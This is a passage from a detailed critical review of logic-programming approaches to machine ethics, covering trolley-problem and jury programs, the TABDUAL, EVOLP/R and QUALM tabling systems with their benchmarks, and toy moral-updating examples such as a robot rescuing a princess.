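| Helping 1/2, revenge 0.2 (fits the published scores) | −0.389 | −1.162 | Watch |
| Helping 1/2, revenge 0.01 (as printed in the table) | −0.389 | −0.307 | Shove |
| Helping 3/5, revenge 0.01 (as printed in the code and the table) | −0.190 | −0.194 | Watch |

Rows 5 and 6 are supposed to differ only in how likely the man is to die near the switch. If both rows use a revenge probability of 0.01 and the helping probability that fits the rest of the table, Ian shoves the man in both. The published difference comes from the higher risk of revenge in one row, so it doesn't support the lesson about the man's death.

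Using 3/5 throughout would restore that lesson by a margin of 0.004 but would also change the decision in rows 1 and 7 from shoving to watching. The lessons about help and revenge would then have to come from rows 8 to 11.

A more serious problem is that the formulas mostly ignore the death of the man Ian shoves. In row 1 he dies with probability 0.65, because he is certain to die if he lands on the track and has an even chance of dying if he lands near the switch. The program counts his death only if he lands on the track and stops the trolley, or if he lands on the track, fails to stop it, and all five die. These outcomes have a combined probability of 0.15. If he dies near the switch, the program doesn't count his death, even when the five die too. The line for that case also omits the 0.7 chance that he lands near the switch.

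So the program underestimates the harm of both shoving and watching. If it counted every expected death but kept −10 for revenge and the printed revenge probabilities, it would choose shoving in every row except row 11, whether the helping probability is 1/2 or 3/5. Most of its decisions to watch therefore result from omitting outcomes in which only some of the five die.

The decision in row 11 depends on the utility assigned to revenge. Han and colleagues set it at −10, which makes revenge against Ian twice as bad as the deaths of all five. They interpret the row as showing that the decision maker's own safety comes before other factors, but that priority results from the number they chose. With a utility of −8, Ian would shove the man in row 11 too.

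Adding revenge and deaths together also hides the moral question of whether Ian's fear for himself should ever outweigh other people's lives. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) address conflicting moral considerations with a planner that treats them as multiple objectives. It uses the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's method of hypothetical retrospection, which assesses a decision by how it would look in hindsight from its possible outcomes. They test the planner on whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

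### Uncertainty and the ban on intentional killing

The revised Footbridge program has no constraint against intentional killing. Its only constraint stops Ian from both watching and shoving, so the program chooses between them by expected utility alone. In a separate prose discussion, Han and colleagues conclude that the doctrine of double effect still forbids the shove, because Ian uses the man as a means of stopping the trolley, but that the doctrine of triple effect permits it, because Ian hopes the man will survive and throw the switch.

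If double effect does forbid the shove, a program that applied it would choose to watch in all eleven rows, whatever the probabilities. It is also doubtful that the doctrines disagree here. If the relevant harm is the man's death, Ian doesn't need it, so it is a side effect and double effect doesn't forbid it as a means. If the harm is being thrown off a bridge, Ian throws him to get him to the switch, so triple effect should forbid it too.

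Han and colleagues make a better case about Loop Track. They argue that even if the man on the loop might notice the trolley and get out of the way, throwing the switch would still count as intentional killing, because Ned would do it only if he hoped that the trolley would hit the man. A low chance of success plausibly doesn't remove an intention, since an assassin who will probably miss still intends to kill. But the argument assumes that Ned intends whatever he needs to happen for his action to have a point. Kamm rejects this assumption, so a defender of triple effect could accept that the man might escape and still deny that Ned intends the trolley to hit him.

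### A jury that did not see the shove

In the third program, a man has died on the side track and witnesses saw Ian on the bridge, but nobody saw a shove. The jury has to decide whether Ian violated the doctrine of double effect by shoving the man intentionally.

Ian may have been running in a hurry, and the bridge may have been slippery. Either fact could point to an accident, and without evidence each has a probability of 0.4. The program sets the probability of an intentional shove at 0.97 if neither is true, 0.45 if the bridge was slippery but Ian was not running, 0.55 if he was running but the bridge was not slippery, and 0.05 if both are true.

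If the jury knows one fact but not the other, P-log averages over the unknown one. For example, if the bridge was slippery but nobody knows whether Ian was running, the probability of an intentional shove is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.29.

The verdicts are abducibles, and the probability determines which of them the program can assume. Slightly simplified, the rules are:

```
expect(verdict(X)) ← highly_probable(X).
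highly_probable(guilty_beyond_reasonable_doubt) ← pr_iShv(P), P > 0.95.
highly_probable(not_guilty) ← pr_iShv(P), P < 0.6.
```

`pr_iShv(P)` gives the probability P of an intentional shove, given the available evidence. If P is between 0.6 and 0.95, the program cannot assume a verdict, which Han and colleagues interpret as a need for more evidence.

The paper reports results of 0.05, 0.29 and 0.97, and of 0.79 when the jury knows only that the bridge was not slippery. The code gives 0.80 for that last case (0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.97 = 0.802), but neither value leads to a verdict. The table adds the remaining combinations, calculated from the same code.

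| | Bridge slippery | Bridge not slippery | Bridge unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian running | 0.05, not guilty | 0.55, not guilty | 0.35, not guilty |
| Ian not running | 0.45, not guilty | 0.97, guilty | 0.76, no verdict |
| Running unknown | 0.29, not guilty | 0.80, no verdict | 0.597, not guilty |

The jury convicts only if it can rule out both innocent explanations. With no evidence about either, it acquits because 0.597 is just under the 0.6 cutoff. If the initial probabilities of running and slipperiness were 0.39 instead of 0.4, it would start with no verdict.

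The example shows that the system can revise a verdict consistently as evidence arrives, which fits Han and colleagues' description of their work as a proof of principle. They invented the probabilities and give no data for them, so the example can't show how likely Ian is to be guilty or how real juries weigh evidence. Saptawijaya and Pereira later call the example "contrived". Their 2016 book includes the model of uncertain actions.

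The 0.95 threshold comes from a 2006 comment by the American judge Jon O. Newman on putting a number on reasonable doubt. In *Taking “Beyond a Reasonable Doubt” Seriously*, Newman (2019) still supports this number and would tell jurors that they need to reach at least 95 on a scale of certainty from 0 to 100. But he considers it "ill-advised" to express the standard as a probability, partly because jurors would understand "probability" in different ways. P-log avoids some of this ambiguity by defining probability as a degree of belief. Even so, a number calculated from invented probabilities is different from the near certainty that Newman wants jurors to reach.

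Judges don't agree on 0.95 either. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reviews surveys from around 1970 in which judges put the standard at 8.9 out of 10 on average and jurors at 7.9. About a third of the judges chose 100%, a third 90 or 95%, and a third 80%. Lowering the program's threshold to 0.9 would leave all nine results unchanged. At 0.8, the jury would convict Ian after learning only that the bridge was not slippery, because the code gives 0.802. It would not convict him on the erroneous printed figure of 0.79.

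Han and colleagues give no source for the lower threshold, 0.6, and it doesn't match how criminal courts work. Ross explains in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that a court can't end a case with a "maybe", and must acquit if the prosecution hasn't proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A jury may want more evidence during a trial, but at the end a probability of 0.80 should lead to the same verdict as 0.29. Replacing `P < 0.6` with `P =< 0.95` would make the program return the same verdict for both.

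Saptawijaya and Pereira also connect the example to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which they describe as justifying actions to others by principles and exceptions that nobody could reasonably reject. They treat the 0.95 standard as common ground and new evidence as an argument for an exception. For example, if Ian was not running and the bridge seemed dry, the verdict is guilty. If a witness then proves that the bridge was slippery, the probability falls from 0.97 to 0.45 and the jury acquits. This captures how new evidence can defeat an earlier conclusion, but the testimony only gives the jury reason to doubt that Ian shoved the man intentionally. It does not address whether an intentional shove could be justified.

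The program also leaves out the possibility that Ian never touched the man. Its random attribute `shoved` has two values, intentional and not intentional, so every possible world contains a shove. But in the story nobody saw one, and the man could have jumped or slipped. Ross explains that the prosecution normally has to prove both the prohibited act and the state of mind that makes it a crime. The 0.97 covers only the state of mind, so for the combined probability to exceed 0.95, the jury would have to be about 98% sure that Ian shoved the man at all.

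## How tabling reuses earlier reasoning

When an X-ray result reaches the dentist's program, ACORDA reruns the whole query, including the parts that the result doesn't affect. QUALM avoids much of this repetition by *tabling*, which means storing the answers to subgoals (statements that a program has to establish to answer a query) for reuse. Many Prolog systems offer tabling, but standard tabling doesn't work for abduction, because the explanation of a subgoal depends on what the system has already assumed. Pereira and Saptawijaya (2016), in *Abduction and Beyond in Logic Programming with Application to Morality*, describe two systems that deal with this, TABDUAL for abduction and EVOLP/R for updates, and explain how QUALM combines them.

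### Storing an explanation without its context

Their example is a plane that may crash in a storm:

```
storm ← cumulonimbus.
hit_lightning ← storm, low_altitude.
crash ← hit_lightning, storm.
```

The abducibles are `cumulonimbus` (the plane flies into a thundercloud) and `low_altitude`. If a user asks only for an explanation of `storm`, the answer is `[cumulonimbus]`. If the system needs `storm` while explaining the lightning strike, it has already assumed `low_altitude`, so the answer is `[cumulonimbus, low_altitude]`.

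Storing the longer list as the explanation of `storm` would make low flying part of the reason for the storm. The system could instead store each list with the assumptions it had already made. That would be correct, but the system could reuse the stored answer only if exactly the same assumptions came up again.

TABDUAL stores only what the subgoal itself requires and adds the current assumptions later. It rewrites the program so that each predicate has two versions. For `storm`, they are:

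```
storm_ab([cumulonimbus]).
storm(In, Out) ← storm_ab(E), produce_context(Out, In, E).
```

The first line is the table entry. The second line applies whenever another rule needs `storm`. `In` is the list of assumptions so far, `E` is the stored explanation, and `produce_context` merges the two into a new list, `Out`. If `In` and `E` contradict each other, it rejects `E` and tries the next stored explanation.

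The other two rules become:

```
hit_lightning_ab(E) ← storm([low_altitude], E).
crash_ab(E2) ← hit_lightning([], E1), storm(E1, E2).
```

Each rule passes its list of assumptions from one condition to the next. Suppose a user asks for explanations of the storm, the lightning strike and the crash, in that order:

| Query | Assumptions when the program needs `storm` | What TABDUAL does | Explanation it stores |
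|---|---|---|---|
| `storm` | None | Works out the explanation | `[cumulonimbus]` |
| `hit_lightning` | `low_altitude` | Adds the stored explanation of `storm` | `[cumulonimbus, low_altitude]` |
| `crash` | `cumulonimbus`, `low_altitude` | Finds that the list already contains the stored explanation | `[cumulonimbus, low_altitude]` |

If the user instead asks for an explanation of the storm while assuming that the plane did not enter a thundercloud, `produce_context` finds a contradiction and the query fails.

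Here the stored explanation saves almost no work, since `storm` has one rule with one condition. Tabling saves more work when a subgoal depends on more rules. A subgoal may also have several stored explanations, only some of which fit a new context. *Tabling with Interned Terms on Contextual Abduction* (Ibrohim and Saptawijaya, 2019) gives the example of a student who gets good grades either by studying hard or by being healthy and lucky. If a later query assumes that the student did not study hard, the system rejects the first stored explanation and keeps the second, without searching again.

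### Rules for negative goals

Negative goals are harder. To explain why something is *not* the case, a system could find every explanation for it and then choose assumptions that defeat them all. But it couldn't return any answer until it had found every explanation, and there may be a huge or even infinite number of them.

TABDUAL avoids this with the *dual transformation*, which comes from an earlier theory of abduction, ABDUAL, by José Júlio Alferes, Pereira and Terrance Swift. For each statement A, the transformation adds rules for a new statement, `not_A`, that say how A can fail. Pereira and Saptawijaya illustrate it with a library that closes at weekends, and on weekdays if the librarians are absent because of a strike:

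```
closed ← weekend.
closed ← weekday, absent.
absent ← strike.
```

The library is open only if both rules for `closed` fail. Without the lists of assumptions, the dual rules are:

```
not_closed ← rule1_fails, rule2_fails.
rule1_fails ← weekday.
rule2_fails ← weekend.
rule2_fails ← not_absent.
not_absent ← no_strike.
```

To explain why the library is open, TABDUAL first assumes `weekday`, the only way to make rule 1 fail. It can't then assume `weekend`, so it makes rule 2 fail through `not_absent`, which requires `no_strike`. The answer is `[weekday, no_strike]`. If there were other answers, TABDUAL could return this one before looking for them.

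A simple version of the transformation would write out every combination of ways the rules for A can fail, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rules. The version above instead has one layer that requires all the rules to fail and another that lists the ways each can fail. Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *TABDUAL*, prove that the size of the whole rewritten program is then less than nine times that of the original, plus four for each abducible. Size here is the number of conclusions and conditions in the rules. The plane program has size eight and two abducibles, so its rewritten version has a size below 80.

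A compact program can still be slow to query. Saptawijaya and Pereira (2013) point out in *Tabled Abduction in Logic Programs* that answering abductive queries is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

TABDUAL also uses dual rules to check integrity constraints. It adds the goal `not_false` to every query, so an explanation has to make every constraint's conditions fail. For example, suppose that a renovation can also keep the librarians away, but that the city allows renovations only at weekends:

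```
absent ← renovation.
false ← weekday, renovation.
```

The possible explanations for a closed library are now a weekend, a weekday strike and a weekday renovation, but the constraint rules out the renovation.

*Tabling Optimization for Contextual Abduction* (Dewoprabowo and Saptawijaya, 2020) reports that this way of checking constraints can fail when they contain variables. For example, the constraint `false ← q(X), r(X)` means that nothing may be both `q` and `r`. A scenario that assumes `q(0)`, `q(1)` and `r(1)` breaks this constraint, because 1 is both. But TABDUAL checked only 0, assumed that 0 was not `r`, and accepted the scenario. In other cases it rejected explanations that broke no constraint.

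A ban on doing something to *any* person has the same form, so TABDUAL could check the ban for one person and miss another. The moral examples in *Abduction and Beyond* don't use integrity constraints, so the fault doesn't affect their results. It would matter if someone tried to run the 2009 ban on intentional killing in this system and the ban had to cover several people. Dewoprabowo and Saptawijaya's solution works out in advance which sets of assumptions break a constraint, then rejects any explanation that contains one of those sets.

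### Keeping stored answers up to date

A stored answer may become wrong when the facts change. EVOLP/R, a simplified form of an earlier system called Evolving Logic Programs, handles such changes. Updates in the earlier system can add new rules, but EVOLP/R allows updates only to fluents, which are statements whose truth can change over time.

The system records when a fluent becomes true and, if that changes, when its opposite becomes true, without ever overwriting the earlier entry. To answer a query about a given time, it finds the most recent entry up to that time. If a renovation starts at time 4 and stops at time 7, `renovation` is true for a query about time 5 and false for one about time 8.

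Rules can change too, because EVOLP/R gives each rule a named switch, which is itself a fluent. The renovation rule becomes:

```
absent ← rule_renovation, renovation.
```

While `rule_renovation` is true, the rule works as before. Making it false turns the rule off without deleting it, and the program can turn it on again later. The same mechanism lets an agent change its moral rules, but only by turning on or off rules that are already in the program.

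EVOLP/R also computes when a conclusion became true, by taking the latest time among its conditions. If the switch has been on since time 1 and the renovation started at time 4, the librarians have been absent since time 4.

EVOLP/R waits for a query before revising its stored answers. Saptawijaya and Pereira (2013) explain in *Incremental tabling for query-driven propagation of logic program updates* that the system keeps updates pending until someone makes a query, then activates those up to the time of the query. A feature of XSB Prolog called incremental tabling then revises only the stored answers that depend on these updates. So a query about time 5 takes account of the start of the renovation, while the update for time 7 stays pending.

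The first version of EVOLP/R stored each answer together with the time of the query. This made it harder to reuse answers, because asking the same question about times 5 and 6 produced two separate entries. The second version stores only the time at which the fluent became true, which doesn't depend on the query time.

### How QUALM combines the two

In QUALM, each table entry contains both an explanation and a time. The rule for the lightning strike becomes:

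```
hit_lightning_ab(E2, T) ←
    low_altitude([], E1, T1), storm(E1, E2, T2), latest([T1, T2], T).
```

E2 is the explanation, and T is the later of the two times. `low_altitude` is now a separate condition, whereas TABDUAL put it straight into the list of assumptions. QUALM needs the separate condition because an update may later turn the assumption into a fact, and XSB must then identify which stored answers depend on it.

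Pereira and Saptawijaya first tried to join the systems in 2014, keeping ACORDA's `expect` and `consider` rules. The combined system could store individual assumptions but not the explanation of a subgoal such as `storm`, so it lost most of the benefit of tabling. They therefore left those rules out of QUALM.

Counterfactuals require both abduction and updating. Consider "if lightning had not hit the plane, it would not have crashed", an example that applies QUALM's published procedure to the plane program:

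1. Abduction explains the lightning and the crash by `[cumulonimbus, low_altitude]`. Updating then adds both assumptions to the program as facts.
2. A second update turns on `make_not(hit_lightning)`, which blocks the rule for the lightning strike.
3. QUALM queries `crash` again. The stored answers for `hit_lightning` and `crash` depend on the blocked rule, so they need revising, but the one for `storm` does not. The crash no longer follows, and the counterfactual is valid.

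QUALM needs abduction to infer the background to the crash, such as the thundercloud, and updating to keep that background fixed while removing the lightning. If there are several possible explanations, it needs to add the rules for the intervention only once and can then repeat the last step for each explanation. Checking whether a counterfactual holds under all of them therefore takes less computation.

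QUALM also records when each past change happened, so it can insert a hypothetical change into the past without undoing what it has learned since. This lets it judge an old decision using present knowledge. A system that overwrites its facts would first have to restore the old ones.

Sabili, Saptawijaya and Pereira later published the first complete description of the combined transformation and a new prototype, QUALM*, in *Intelligent Agents via Joint Tabling of Logic Program Abduction and Updating*. They also found three problems that the original design did not cover. The first concerned rule switches. Suppose two rules explain `p`, one by `a` and the other by `b`, and an update turns off the first rule at time 3. A query at time 4 should return only `b`, but the system returned both. In a moral program, a principle could therefore keep producing decisions after the agent had abandoned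 it. QUALM* prevents this by recording when each rule is on.

The second problem was that negative goals could go wrong in two ways. Every rule starts with its switch off at time 0, so the system always found that a negative goal held at that time without any assumptions. If the rules behind a negative goal contained only abducibles, the system could not assign the goal a time and returned no answer. The third problem concerned updates to abducibles, which are needed when an agent commits to an explanation or a decision.

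QUALM*'s main example is an agent that looks after an elderly patient. The agent decides to prepare a meal because the patient is hungry, then learns that the patient wears a denture and changes to a soft meal.

### What the measurements show

Saptawijaya and Pereira tested TABDUAL on a machine with a 2.26 GHz processor and 2 GB of memory. To see what tabling saves, they compared the system with a version that stored no explanations. The test program is a chain of about a thousand predicates, where `q1000` depends on `q999` and so on down to `q0`. The task is to debug it by explaining why an expected answer is missing. At `q100` there are 101 possible places for the error, and at `q200` the system can reuse all of them and add 100 more.

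Tabling was slightly slower up to about `q300` and faster after that. Saptawijaya and Pereira describe the running time as growing roughly linearly with tabling and exponentially without it. The program's design suggests that growth without tabling is closer to quadratic, because `q1000` has only 1,001 explanations and each passes through at most a thousand rules. This test therefore doesn't show that tabling removes exponential growth.

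A second test used a similar program to compare three ways of creating dual rules. TABDUAL can write them all in advance, write all the dual rules for a predicate together when a query needs them, or write them one at a time as a query needs them.

| | All in advance | When needed, together | When needed, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to rewrite the program | 1.674 s | 1.164 s | 1.164 s |
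| Total time, including the queries | 1.929 s | 1.521 s | 1.620 s |
| Time to the first explanation of the largest query | Not reported | 0.0146 s | 0.0003 s |

The queries needed only 60% of the dual rules in the second layer, so writing the rest wasted time. Writing the dual rules together is fastest if the user wants every explanation, but an agent that needs only one acceptable explanation gets it much sooner if TABDUAL writes them one at a time. Saptawijaya and Pereira found the same order in *Towards Practical Tabled Abduction in Logic Programs*, using a smaller program of 1,202 rules, with total times of 0.826, 0.601 and 0.651 seconds.

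Tabling doesn't always save time. The *N*-queens puzzle is to place *N* queens on an *N*-by-*N* chessboard so that none attacks another. TABDUAL stored the arrangements that failed, but for boards of up to 11 queens it was slower than the version without tabling, because checking whether two queens attack each other is so quick. When Saptawijaya and Pereira slowed the check artificially by repeating it up to 400 times, tabling was up to 15% faster.

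Later work tried to shrink the tables. In 2017, Syukri Perkasa, Saptawijaya and Pereira made TABDUAL keep only minimal explanations, discarding any that contained a smaller one. Ibrohim and Saptawijaya instead stored each repeated term once and pointed every table entry that uses it to that copy. This method used less space and found all the explanations faster, but took longer to find the first. XSB can't combine the two methods.

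Dewoprabowo and Saptawijaya reduced the tables further by not storing predicates that are easy to work out again, such as those whose rules contain only abducibles and simple facts. They tested this on a real problem from cancer research, which asks what combination of drug effects on genes would explain the activity of certain proteins. The full query has eight subgoals. They gave each run seven hours and cleared the tables between queries:

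| Version | Most subgoals completed |
|---|---|
| Minimal explanations only | 5 |
| With fewer stored predicates | 6 |
| With fewer stored predicates and the new check for constraints | 7 |

No version completed all eight, even with the problem simplified by removing an argument that made no difference. In the completed runs, the tables used at most about half a megabyte of memory, so storage was probably not the main obstacle. Dewoprabowo and Saptawijaya suggest there were too many explanations to get through in the time available.

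The 2017 version completed the eight-part query only by starting with one subgoal, keeping the tables, and adding the other subgoals one by one. This is good evidence that reusing explanations helps with hard queries. It also means that a system given such a query for the first time may not answer it within seven hours.

None of these benchmarks is a moral scenario. The trolley programs have two or three possible actions and a handful of rules, so recomputing an explanation takes almost no time. In one of the moral examples in *Abduction and Beyond*, QUALM reuses a stored decision to divert the trolley after receiving new information about the track, but Pereira and Saptawijaya give no timings. Tabling could matter for an agent that makes many related decisions from a large body of knowledge, but nobody has yet written a moral program that large for QUALM.

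### The state of the software

QUALM is named after the motto "No morality without qualm". InterProlog's *Welcoming “Programming Machine Ethics”* (2016) described it as an experimental open-source project and announced support for it in Prolog Studio, a programming tool, with a menu of examples and diagrams of how the rules depend on one another.

The code is still public on GitHub as *Qualm*, by the user merah-putih, with 73 commits but no published release. It is unclear whether anyone still maintains it. The later improvements came out as separate prototypes, QUALM* for the combined system and TabdualSC for the 2020 work on abduction, so the original QUALM may not include their corrections.

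## How agents change their moral rules and justify past decisions

QUALM's rule switches let an agent adopt a moral rule, drop it and adopt it again. Saptawijaya and Pereira call this moral updating. They suggest an agent might need to do this when an authority imposes a new rule or when another culture has different ones. Their example is a story about a robot that tries to rescue a princess from a castle.

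### The robot and the princess

The castle has two guards, a giant spider and a human ninja, and the robot has to defeat one of them. With the lines rearranged, its program is:

```
guard(spider).    utilVal(spider, 0.4).
guard(ninja).     utilVal(ninja, 0.7).
human(ninja).

survive_from(G) ← utilVal(G,V), V > 0.6.

intend_savePrincess ← guard(G), fight(G), survive_from(G).    (utilitarian)
intend_savePrincess ← guard(G), fight(G).                     (knight)
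```

`fight(G)` is an abducible, and `utilVal` gives how likely the robot is to survive fighting each guard. Under the utilitarian rule, the robot intends a rescue only if this value is above 0.6, while under the knight rule it intends one whatever the risk. "Utilitarian" is an odd name, since the rule takes only the robot's own welfare into account.

Saptawijaya and Pereira work through four plots, each with the query `intend_savePrincess`:

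| Plot | Rules switched on | Assumption imposed by the princess | What the robot assumes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | Nothing | The robot doesn't intend a rescue |
| 2 | Utilitarian | None | `fight(ninja)` | The robot kills the ninja and survives |
| 3 | Utilitarian | `not fight(ninja)` | Nothing | The query fails and the robot gives up |
| 4 | Utilitarian and knight | `not fight(ninja)` | `fight(spider)` | The robot fights the spider and doesn't survive |

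In plot 1, no active rule concludes `intend_savePrincess`, so the query fails. In plot 2, the utilitarian rule rejects fighting the spider, because 0.4 is below the threshold, and accepts fighting the ninja. QUALM stores `[fight(ninja)]` as the explanation.

In plot 3, the princess objects to killing a human. Her own program has a rule that Saptawijaya and Pereira name after Gandhi:

```
follow_gandhi ← guard(G), human(G), not fight(G).
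```

The ninja is the only human guard, so to follow this rule she has to assume `not fight(ninja)`. She imposes that assumption on the robot, and QUALM starts the robot's query with it. The assumption contradicts the stored explanation, `fight(ninja)`, and the utilitarian rule has no other explanation, so the query fails. The failure alone doesn't show whether the robot has no rule to act on, as in plot 1, or has a rule it can't satisfy, as here.

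In plot 4, the princess insists on a rescue and activates the knight rule. Fighting either the ninja or the spider would satisfy this rule, but her earlier assumption still excludes the ninja. That leaves the spider, but a further query, `survive_from(spider)`, fails.

Saptawijaya and Pereira say that a new moral rule may override the old ones, but turning on its switch can't do this alone. The knight and utilitarian rules have the same conclusion, so turning on a second rule only adds ways to reach it. Any fight that satisfies the utilitarian rule also satisfies the knight rule, so the utilitarian rule makes no difference in plot 4. If the princess withdrew her objection, the query would return both fights, and neither rule would favour the safer one. In this story, only the assumption `not fight(ninja)` overrides a rule.

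That assumption covers less than the princess's principle. The robot never receives the Gandhi rule itself, so if another human replaced the ninja, nothing would stop the robot from killing him. The rule also has a fault, because it requires only that there be *some* human guard whom the robot doesn't fight. With two human guards, sparing one would satisfy it. If both guards were spiders, the princess couldn't follow it at all. A constraint would express the ban better:

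```
false ← guard(G), human(G), fight(G).
```

However, this is a constraint with a variable, the sort that TABDUAL could check for one person and miss for another.

### When two moral rules conflict

The story first appeared in 2010 as an ACORDA program connected to a three-dimensional animation. In *Prospective Storytelling Agents*, Lopes and Pereira put the two guards on two bridges over a river, so the robot can cross either bridge or stay where it is. If its chance of survival is too low, it stays, unless it has a moral rule that princesses in distress must be saved.

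This robot also chooses to fight a man rather than a spider, because the man is the safer opponent. The princess is angry that it killed a human and gives it a rule against killing humans. In the next round both guards are human, so the robot can't obey both moral rules.

In this case, the agent still makes a choice. By default, it chooses the option that violates the fewest rules and satisfies the most goals, so it kills a guard and saves the princess. If the only moral rules are the duty to rescue and the ban on killing, staying violates the first and crossing violates the second. The rescue wins because it is also a goal and so counts twice. The count ignores how bad it is to kill a guard or to leave a prisoner in a castle, so adding a trivial rule against crossing bridges could change the result.

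Lopes and Pereira also tried other ways of settling the conflict, including preference rules. Their robot can also ask the user for moral advice. This is sensible when nobody has foreseen the conflict, but it leaves the moral judgment to the user.

### A decision made in fog

An agent's verdict can also change because it learns a new fact while its moral rule stays the same. It may then have to defend a decision that it would no longer make. Saptawijaya and Pereira's example is a version of Loop on a foggy day. The agent can see only part of the side track and takes it to be straight. Slightly simplified, the program is:

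```
foggy.
on_side(man).
heavy(man).

track(loop) ← not foggy.
track(straight) ← foggy.

turned ← divert.
hit(Y) ← turned, on_side(Y).

saved ← turned, track(straight).
saved ← hit(Y), heavy(Y), track(loop).
```

The goal is `saved`, and the agent reaches it by assuming `divert`. On a straight track, the change of direction is enough to save the five. On a looping track, the trolley also has to hit something heavy. After the agent has diverted the trolley, the fog lifts, and an update replaces `foggy` with `not foggy`. The usual test for double effect now gives a different answer:

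| | In the fog | After the fog lifts |
|---|---|---|
| Side track, according to the program | Straight | Looping |
| If the trolley had not hit the man, the five would have died | Not valid | Valid |
| Hitting the man | A side effect | A means |
| Double effect | Permits diverting the trolley | Forbids it |

To defend its decision, the agent can use a *compound counterfactual*, which combines present knowledge with a different past action, to test whether acting differently would have led to something better. Here, the agent tests whether the five would have lived if it had known about the loop and not diverted the trolley. *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality* notes that QUALM can test this by changing the past decision while keeping the later knowledge that the track loops.

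The claim is not valid, because without the diversion nothing would have saved the five. Pereira and Saptawijaya conclude that acting otherwise would not have been morally better, and that the decision was permissible given what the agent knew. Psychologists call this kind of thought, which compares what happened with something worse, a downward counterfactual.

Clearing the agent is reasonable, but the compound counterfactual contributes very little. Its answer doesn't depend on the loop, because the five would also have died if the track had been straight and the agent had done nothing. It also fails for the wrong reason under the published three-step procedure. The first step has to explain why the agent diverted the trolley and the five were *not* saved, but in this program diverting the trolley does save them. The semifactual "even if the agent had not diverted the trolley, the five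 would still have lived" is a better test because its first step succeeds, and it fails only when the system works out what would have happened.

The phrase "no morally better" is also a problem. Doing nothing would have led to five deaths instead of one, but given what the agent knows now, double effect forbids diverting the trolley. Someone who accepts that doctrine should therefore say that doing nothing would have been the right choice. Saptawijaya and Pereira accept that the agent would not have diverted the trolley if it had known about the loop. The agent's justification comes instead from the first column of the table, which needs only the ordinary counterfactual and what the agent knew at the time.

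The program also doesn't quite represent the agent's mistake about the track. Under its rules, the side track is straight in fog and becomes a loop when the fog lifts. If the man had been too light to stop the trolley, the program would still derive in the fog that diverting the trolley saves the five, even though they would die. Separate statements for how the track looks and what shape it is would fix this and let a programmer ask whether the agent should have checked before acting.

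### The man in the cart

The cart case continues this story. Once the agent realises that the man on the side track is too light, it can push the heavy cart off the bridge. In the same simplified notation, the new lines are:

```
heavy(cart).
on_bridge(cart).

on_side(Z) ← inside(Z,X), push(X).
on_side(X) ← push(X), on_bridge(X).
```

The solution is now `[divert, push(cart)]`. The agent then learns that a heavy man was inside the cart, so the trolley hits him too. Pereira and Saptawijaya published two accounts of this case. Both conclude that triple effect permits the push, but they justify it differently:

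| Counterfactual | *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics* | *Abduction and Beyond* |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody had pushed the man, the trolley would not have hit him | Not valid, which is the main justification | Not tested, but a push of the man can't explain the hit |
| If nobody had pushed the cart, the trolley would not have hit the man | Valid, which is further support | Valid, which is the main justification |

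The survey's main justification follows the earlier test for triple effect, in which a valid counterfactual about pushing the man counts against the agent. *Abduction and Beyond* instead uses a valid counterfactual about pushing the cart, and counts it in the agent's favour. But pushing the cart also pushes the man inside it, so the result depends on whether the user names the man or the cart.

The supporting argument in *Abduction and Beyond* is fragile too. Pushing the man can't explain the hit because the program lacks the fact `on_bridge(fat_man)`. But in the story he is on the bridge, inside the cart. If a programmer adds this fact, pushing him becomes a possible explanation and the argument fails. The survey's version still works with the fact added, provided that the push of the cart stays in the background, because the man still ends up on the track with the cart.

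A more serious problem is that neither justification depends on what the agent knew. The agent's natural defence is that it didn't know anyone was in the cart. But if it had known, the facts and rules would be the same as they are after it learns about the man, so both accounts would still permit the push. Now suppose that the agent knows about the man, that the cart is too light to stop the trolley by itself, and that the agent pushes it because the man is heavy. This is Loop-Push with the man inside a cart, and triple effect should forbid it. But removing `heavy(cart)` changes neither counterfactual in the table, so both accounts would permit using the man's body to stop the trolley.

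If the cart is heavy, however, the agent hardly needs triple effect, because the cart would stop the trolley without the man and double effect already permits the push. Both accounts also leave out the lighter man, who is still on the side track. Under the program's rules, the trolley hits two people.

### Principles, exceptions and Scanlon

The second defence of the agent in the fog is that its action falls under an exception. Double effect forbids diverting the trolley onto a loop, but triple effect permits it because nobody pushed the man onto the track. Pereira and Saptawijaya connect this with T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which they had already used for their jury. In *The Potential of Logic Programming as a Computational Tool to Model Morality*, they list justification by contractualism as one of three aspects of morality suited to logic programming.

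On this reading of Scanlon, an action that breaks a general principle is impermissible unless some further consideration justifies an exception. The justification must rest on common ground that "others could not reasonably object to".

Logic programs are well suited to changing moral rules. Default negation lets a principle hold until the program can prove an exception, and an update can add the fact that proves it. The two trolley examples are less convincing. Triple effect permits everything that double effect permits, and more. If triple effect is always available as an exception to double effect, the agent is simply following triple effect.

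The exception also fits the foggy case badly. Kamm's doctrine of triple effect covers someone who acts *because* a harm will occur, but the agent in the fog thought the track was straight, so it can't have diverted the trolley in the expectation that the man would stop it. The doctrine could support the same decision on a clear day, when the agent can see the loop.

Saptawijaya and Pereira also read the princess story as an argument. The robot justifies killing the ninja by its utilitarian rule, and the princess replies with an exception for humans. The robot then defends giving up by citing the conflict between the two rules, and she answers with the knight rule. The programs contain none of these justifications. The robot receives only an assumption and a change of switch, and it would receive the same ones if the princess had no reason.

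The larger omission is that the programs don't test whether anyone could reasonably object to a rule. The ninja could object to a rule that lets the robot kill him because he is the easier opponent. If a robot can have complaints, it could object to the knight rule, which sends it into a fight it might not survive. The man on the loop could obviously object to triple effect. None of the programs represents these objections or compares them with what other people would lose under a different rule. The programmer decides in advance which exceptions exist, and the system checks whether their conditions hold.

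A program could represent more of this. A programmer might list the burdens each rule places on each person affected, then reject a rule if some alternative would spare that person without placing an equally heavy burden on anyone else. The reasoning would then at least include the burden on the ninja. But someone would still have to make the difficult judgments about how heavy the burdens are and which complaints are reasonable. Saptawijaya and Pereira acknowledge that they show "only an informal form of argumentation" and leave a formal system to future research.

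### Commands and reasons

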